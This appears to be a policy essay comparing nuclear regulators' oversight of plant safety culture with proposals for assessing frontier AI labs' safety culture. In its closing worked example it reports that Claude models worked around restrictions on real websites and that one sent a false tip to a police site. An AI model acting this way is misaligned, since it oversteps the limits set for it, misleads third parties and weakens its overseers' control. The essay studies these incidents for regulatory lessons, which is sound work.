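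Under the same decision, White findings no longer add up to put a plant in Column 3, and those the licensee identifies itself no longer count towards its column. A plant with three White findings will therefore avoid the independent examination of its culture, although the NRC can still send inspectors to check whether the plant's staff feel free to raise concerns. No plant had reached Column 3 through White findings since 2015. The NRC staff took this to mean that the change would have little effect, while Crowell thought it might show that the old rule was working.

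### Fewer hours and fewer documented findings

The NRC staff proposed larger changes in March. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0014, 2026) recommends a 38% cut to the inspections that every plant receives. The table shows the annual inspection hours for a typical site with two reactors.

| Inspection area | Previous hours | Proposed hours |
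|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem identification, performance indicators and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The staff kept at least two resident inspectors at every site and all the existing inspection subjects. But they recommended spending fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion, the process that damaged Davis-Besse, citing industry performance and survey data.

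SECY-26-0014 also proposed abolishing the problem identification and resolution team inspection, which examined every two years whether a licensee found and corrected its own problems. The procedure that included this inspection had produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other, but only 12 were White and the team had found none of those. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* objected that this misrepresented the team's purpose, which was to judge whether the licensee's whole system for correcting problems worked. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* supported keeping the fresh perspective of inspectors from outside the plant.

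The commissioners kept the inspection but reduced it. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 25 March, it takes place every three years, with two fewer inspectors, and covers only the licensee's corrective action programme, its system for recording and fixing problems. The staff had also proposed a new annual engineering inspection, which the commissioners changed to every three years. Obadina and Siwy calculate in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that keeping the first inspection adds 35 hours a year to the staff's proposal, while making the engineering inspection less frequent removes about 117. If nothing else changed, the total cut would be slightly over 40%, although the NRC's public summary still gives 38%.

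The commissioners also approved a new test for whether a problem is serious enough to document as a finding. In general, the problem must now have had some actual impact, for instance on the plant's stability or the working of a safety system. If an error reduces a safety margin but the equipment can still do its job, inspectors will treat the error as minor, though the licensee must still correct it.

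This matters for safety culture because much of the evidence about it consists of small failings that have not yet had consequences. A careless test of a pump that happened to work may reveal as much about staff habits as a careless test of a pump that failed. Under the new rule, inspectors would probably document only the second. Crowell noted that some problems will now appear only in the licensee's own records, so the NRC will depend more on the organisation whose culture is in question. Fewer findings also mean fewer themes, unless NRC staff lower the thresholds. If the number of findings falls after 2026, it will be hard to tell whether plants have improved or inspectors are recording less.

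In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) feared that the combined changes could "turn a proactive process into a reactive one". He voted for the new test but asked that public inspection reports include information on how licensees recorded the problems inspectors found, so that later inspectors could check the corrections.

The regulator bases its case for the changes mainly on the industry's record. The annual number of events that could have been steps towards a serious accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Unplanned shutdowns are roughly half as frequent as in the early years of the process, and the average annual number of findings more serious than Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. Inspection hours fell by only 7% over the whole period. The NRC staff also argued that the old test for documenting findings was subjective, and that other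 federal agencies concentrate formal enforcement on serious, wilful or repeated violations.

These figures show that American plants became safer by several measures under the heavier inspection regime. They don't show how much of the improvement the inspections caused, or whether it will last without them. NRC staff listed later detection of declining performance as a possible drawback of the lighter regime. That regime will depend heavily on resident inspectors, who will take on work from regional specialists. The NRC reported that seven of its resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, although staffing had improved on previous years.

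### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

The Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI) checks observable matters, such as a plant's organisation, staffing and procedures, against its requirements. It discusses values and basic assumptions with the licensee separately, aiming to get the licensee to reflect on its own culture rather than to reach a verdict.

ENSI's approach of discussing culture with managers follows from the idea that rules don't change basic assumptions, and it gives managers less reason to stage their answers. But if they learn something uncomfortable about their organisation and do nothing, the discussion gives ENSI no power to compel them. It has to wait until the weakness shows up in something it can inspect. American inspectors, by contrast, draw conclusions about culture from the same findings that determine a plant's rating, so licensees have more reason both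 to take those conclusions seriously and to dispute them.

Britain's ONR relies on broad legal duties. A standard condition in every nuclear site licence requires management systems that "give due priority to safety". The licensee decides how to meet the condition, and ONR can take enforcement action if the licensee fails to do so. This is close to the general requirement that the IAEA recommends. ONR also places each site under routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced regulatory attention, and its Chief Nuclear Inspector publishes the levels in an annual report. More attention means more inspection and more contact with senior managers, so ONR can increase the pressure on a licensee without telling it how to run its organisation.

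### The regulator's own culture

All these approaches assume that the regulator notices things the licensee has missed. Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulators often did not. On 11 March that year, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the regulators had come to serve the interests of the operator, TEPCO.

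The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's site could cause a total loss of power, but NISA did not make TEPCO act. In the early 1990s, another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It decided they did not need to and asked the operators to help write the justification.

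If a regulator accepts good arguments for doing nothing about a hazard, the operator learns that such an argument is an acceptable response. More detailed rules would probably not have solved the problem, because the people writing them shared the industry's belief that a severe accident would not happen in Japan. More dialogue might not have helped either, since two organisations with the same blind spot can talk frankly without either noticing it. In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with a new one outside the industry ministry. The IAEA's 2019 guidelines help regulators assess their own safety culture.

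A regulator's priorities are also part of its culture. Investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, found that the NRC had become preoccupied with licensing new plants and paid too little attention to those already running. Crowell recalled this finding in his March 2026 vote, because the NRC is again turning towards new reactors. In its decision that month, the NRC referred to its focus shifting "from oversight to licensing" and asked for a plan to train regional inspectors for licensing work.

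Crowell voted for most of the changes but wanted the staff to specify by the end of 2026 what evidence would show that the changes had harmed oversight. The commissioners' decision omits that deadline but requires an assessment of the cumulative effects within two years of the final reactor rules that the NRC is writing under the executive order. It also allows the staff to adjust inspections again if safety performance declines significantly.

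## Proposals that AI regulators assess frontier labs' safety culture

No regulator yet examines the safety culture of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the way nuclear regulators examine a plant's. Comparisons between AI and nuclear power are common, though. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many concern weapons and treaties, but a newer group deals with domestic regulation, and one of its central recommendations is that labs build a strong safety culture. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's former safety lead had called for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before model releases.

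The specific proposals differ mainly in who would assess a lab's culture and what would happen if the assessment went badly.

### Assessment by a regulator

An early proposal, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), would require a lab to show its regulator, before developing or deploying a high-risk system, that certain risks were below set thresholds. The paper's illustrative limit for loss of human control over AI is 1 in 100,000. Most of the evidence would be technical, such as tests of a model's behaviour, but the lab might also have to provide evidence of its safety culture or get "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors. The paper's model for this is the IAEA's visiting expert teams, who observe work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and look at past decisions.

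A lab with a weak culture could therefore lose its permission to proceed. But a pass mark conflicts with the IAEA's advice against overall verdicts, and nuclear researchers have found no established threshold for a healthy score. Wasil and colleagues also don't explain how a culture score should change an estimate of 1 in 100,000. A culture score may be more useful for helping the regulator decide how far to trust the lab's other evidence.

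Bennett, writing on the online forum LessWrong, argues that periodic inspections and standard reports are inadequate for complex, fast-moving and dangerous industries. Bennett instead proposes "dedicated continuous supervision", in which government staff follow one company closely and have extensive rights to information. Bennett finds banking a more useful model than America's resident nuclear inspectors, and considers an office inside the lab optional. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. Similar teams would be affordable for AI, since only three to six American companies work at the frontier.

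Bennett builds on Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), which proposes letting supervisors block, delay, modify or reverse the deployment of a model. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how bank supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and require changes when they see worrying patterns.

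These supervisors would learn about more than culture, but over several years they could form a picture of a lab's safety culture close to the kind the IAEA describes. They would start by examining how the lab manages risk, and leave the lab responsible for managing it. Later ordering detailed changes to the lab's safety reviews would move them towards prescription. Long contact also makes it easier for supervisors to adopt the company's point of view. Wills suggests moving them to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised.

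### Private auditors and industry peers

Other proposals give the work to private bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would evaluate the models, and states would have to pause development of any that posed an unacceptable risk. Accredited private bodies would audit the labs' governance, including their safety culture, partly because such audits seem less likely to require sensitive information. The proposal specifies no such pause after a bad governance audit. The audits would mainly make labs' practices more transparent, which might put pressure on the labs to improve.

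Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect a serious look at culture to require much more sensitive information. They describe four levels of audit:

- Level 1 takes from a few weeks to a few months, costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and relies heavily on the lab's own statements.
- Level 2 takes months and costs about $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff across the company to compare its policies with what people do.
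- Level 3 lasts several years and could cost several million dollars annually. Auditors can examine any process, read internal messages about safety as they are sent, and assess safety culture across the company's different functions.
- Level 4 adds unannounced inspections and checks designed to detect deliberate deception.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027, given enough investment. The obstacles to level 3 seem to be mainly technical, such as proving how a lab has used its computing power. Assessors can interview staff and study past decisions without that proof, so a lab could commission a culture assessment sooner.

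The auditors would report to the lab's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public might see only a summary. At level 3, someone other than the lab would have to pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will give labs a reason to accept audits.

Labs could also review each other. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, October 2026) argues that AI companies are "hostages of one another", because one firm's recklessness pressures the rest to follow. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but wants the companies to act now, as the nuclear industry did when it regulated itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants using teams that include staff from other plants. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in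 Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that industry groups have been key to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation, and makes recommendations for similar groups in AI, such as the Frontier Model Forum.

Peer reviewers understand the work and know how another company does it. But AI labs compete directly and guard their methods, while most American utilities of the time had regional monopolies and less to lose by sharing. The NRC, which could fine an operator or close a plant, also backed the nuclear industry's peer reviewers.

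| Proposal | Who assesses culture | Access | Possible consequence of a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative safety | Regulator, using the lab's evidence or independent scores | Site visits, documents, interviews, surveys | No permission to develop or deploy |
| Continuous supervision | Dedicated government staff | Internal documents and staff at all levels | Required changes, or a delayed or blocked deployment |
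| Conditional treaty | Accredited private bodies | Procedures, documents, interviews | Public pressure |
| Frontier AI auditing | Private auditors | Any process and internal safety messages, at level 3 | Criticism in a report to the board, and possibly to regulators |

### The nearest existing rules

The European Union comes closest to a general requirement. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, and includes a measure on the "promotion of a healthy risk culture". Under this measure and a related one on resources, companies that sign the code must allow staff to challenge decisions about risk, maintain channels for reporting concerns, and give risk managers enough resources, independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). They must also remind staff of their whistleblower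 protections every year and must not retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The code has applied to signatories since August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. These measures cover conditions an official can check, such as whether a reporting channel exists. To find out whether staff trust the channel, the Commission would need methods like those nuclear regulators use.

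California's SB 53 protects employees who report problems, but it does not require anyone to assess a lab's safety culture. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing risk for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe from the company's activities. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and update them monthly on the investigation. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The lab writes the framework itself, so it keeps ownership of its commitments but has a reason to promise little.

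According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, a proposed American law called the SAFE AI Act would go further on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators could become something like resident nuclear inspectors if they observed how people make decisions as well as testing models. The bill was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

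In September 2026, the heads of several leading technology companies agreed to a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits them to strong internal controls, board-level supervision and independent external audits (Steinbock, 2026, *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but Steinbock objects that it has no effective means of enforcement. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) adds that companies can define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. An external audit under the accord could cover safety culture, but a company could probably choose a narrower audit.

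### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The case for nuclear-style oversight of labs' culture depends on five claims:

- A lab's culture affects the risks from its models.
- Outsiders can observe that culture.
- The lab has a clear duty to keep its activities safe.
- A competent regulator has enough access and power.
- People broadly agree on the signs of good practice.

Most of the evidence that culture affects risk comes from other industries. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) trace disasters such as the Challenger explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to commercial or schedule pressure and to warnings that had no effect. They see similar conditions in AI companies, including rapid product cycles and safety reviewers who can't veto a release. The parallel is plausible, but it doesn't show how much a better culture would reduce risk at AI companies. Even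 in nuclear power, researchers have found only modest correlations between culture and safety performance.

Safety culture may matter more at an AI lab than at a nuclear plant, because labs design many of their own safety tests and decide what counts as passing. Careless or wishful judgement can directly affect the results. But conscientious staff may still produce a dangerous model, because existing methods for making models behave as intended are unreliable. Brundage and colleagues accept that even a level 3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in those methods.

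In some ways, a lab should be easier to observe than a power plant. Much of its work takes place in code, documents and messages, so an assessor with enough access can see how a decision developed. Published documents reveal much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for "speak-up culture", because xAI's framework includes a promise to protect whistleblowers, and 50% for "risk culture", because it mentions surveying employees. But the survey is about what staff expect from future AI, not how the company treats safety. These scores cover what Schein called espoused values, and an assessor would have to talk to xAI's staff to find out whether they feel able to speak up.

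AI labs' legal duty is less clear than in nuclear power, where the licensee has prime responsibility for safety and the regulator can suspend its licence. Large labs have duties under European and Californian law, but they don't need a licence that a regulator could withdraw. Responsibility is also harder to assign when other companies build products on a lab's model. Kroll and colleagues complain that AI providers disclaim responsibility for harm further down the chain.

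No AI regulator yet combines the access, powers and expertise of an established nuclear regulator. Expertise in behavioural science may be especially scarce, since even the NRC has little of it. AI development is also so fast that an auditor's conclusions about a model can become misleading within days or weeks. Culture changes more slowly, and Brundage and colleagues list it among the things auditors can examine in depth at intervals. A regulator might therefore be able to assess how a lab makes decisions even if it can't keep up with every new model.

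The analogy is probably weakest on agreement about good practice. Hatz notes that there is no consensus about AI's risks comparable to the one about nuclear risks that followed Hiroshima. A lab that takes loss of control seriously and one that considers it science fiction will disagree about what a questioning attitude requires. They could still agree that staff should be able to report problems safely, that reviewers should be able to stop a release, and that managers should fix the problems they find. Assessors could start by looking for these practices, several of which resemble the EU's measure.

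### Two objections

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, supports a safety culture for AI but explains in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) why it will be hard to create. Safety cultures elsewhere rely heavily on routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with familiar dangers. Many AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people, so everyday work rarely reminds staff of them. Established cultures are also hard to change, and labs inherited their norms from start-ups, which value speed, and from academia, where researchers value openness and few expect their work to be dangerous.

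Manheim proposes other routines, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses, analysing future risks and arranging audits. He warns that audits work best where people already care about safety, because otherwise staff treat them as box-ticking. His objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because models now cause small, real incidents that labs can investigate. But competition for customers and talent still rewards speed, and a regulator's conversations with managers won't change that.

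Kroll and colleagues object to treating safety culture as a component that a company can add to make its systems safe. They argue that culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but doesn't make those actions happen. An engineer may be free to raise a concern and still have no influence, as happened before the Challenger launch. They also warn that documents and audits can become rituals that create an appearance of safety.

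This is a good argument against issuing a culture certificate or counting a high score as proof that a model is safe. It is weaker against the kind of assessment the IAEA recommends, which looks for the assumptions behind people's behaviour. Kroll and colleagues also suggest a useful test, which is whether the organisation has agreed in advance to treat a certain concern as decisive. A regulator could ask a lab which test results would stop a release, who has the authority to stop it, and what happened the last time somebody tried.

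### A worked example: Anthropic's unintended model actions

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

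In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

A nuclear-style review would treat this as one fact to explain. Assessors would talk to the people who designed, approved and monitored the evaluation, and compare their accounts with messages and records from the time. They might ask:

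- Why did the evaluation have live internet access, and did anyone object?
- Who was supposed to check what the model did, and did they have time?
- How much of the two months passed before someone noticed, and how much before someone told the police?
- Had staff seen models work around restrictions before, and had they come to regard it as normal?
- After the discovery, did managers look for similar cases elsewhere, and what did they change besides internet access?

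The answers could point to different problems. If nobody noticed the tip for two months, monitoring may have been poor, perhaps because staff assumed that actions in a test had no real effects, and more monitoring would help. If somebody noticed in the first week and kept quiet, they may have feared the consequences or been unsure whom to tell, and more monitoring would do little about either.

The company's response is ambiguous too. Publishing the cases and cutting off internet access may show that Anthropic looks for problems and acts cautiously when it finds them, but a company might do the same because it expected the affected agencies to make the incidents public. The number of incidents is a poor basis for comparing labs, because a lab that looks harder will find more. An assessor would need to know what Anthropic's staff did before the problem became public, and whether they behaved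 similarly in other cases.

Existing law might not prompt such a review. Under SB 53, a developer must report most critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, so a lab that is slow to notice an incident doesn't miss the deadline. A tip that harmed nobody also probably falls outside the law's definition of a critical incident.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's main charge was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development.

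This is the kind of overall verdict the IAEA advises regulators to avoid. Campaigners want to influence the public and investors and, unlike regulators, don't depend on Anthropic's staff speaking frankly to them. A regulator could still use their evidence, because a gap between what a company says and what it does is one of the signs Schein looked for. But the verdict doesn't distinguish between the executives who made the February decision and the teams who run evaluations, or identify what either group should change. A regulator would ask why the executives dropped the commitments, who argued against it, and what would now make the company stop.
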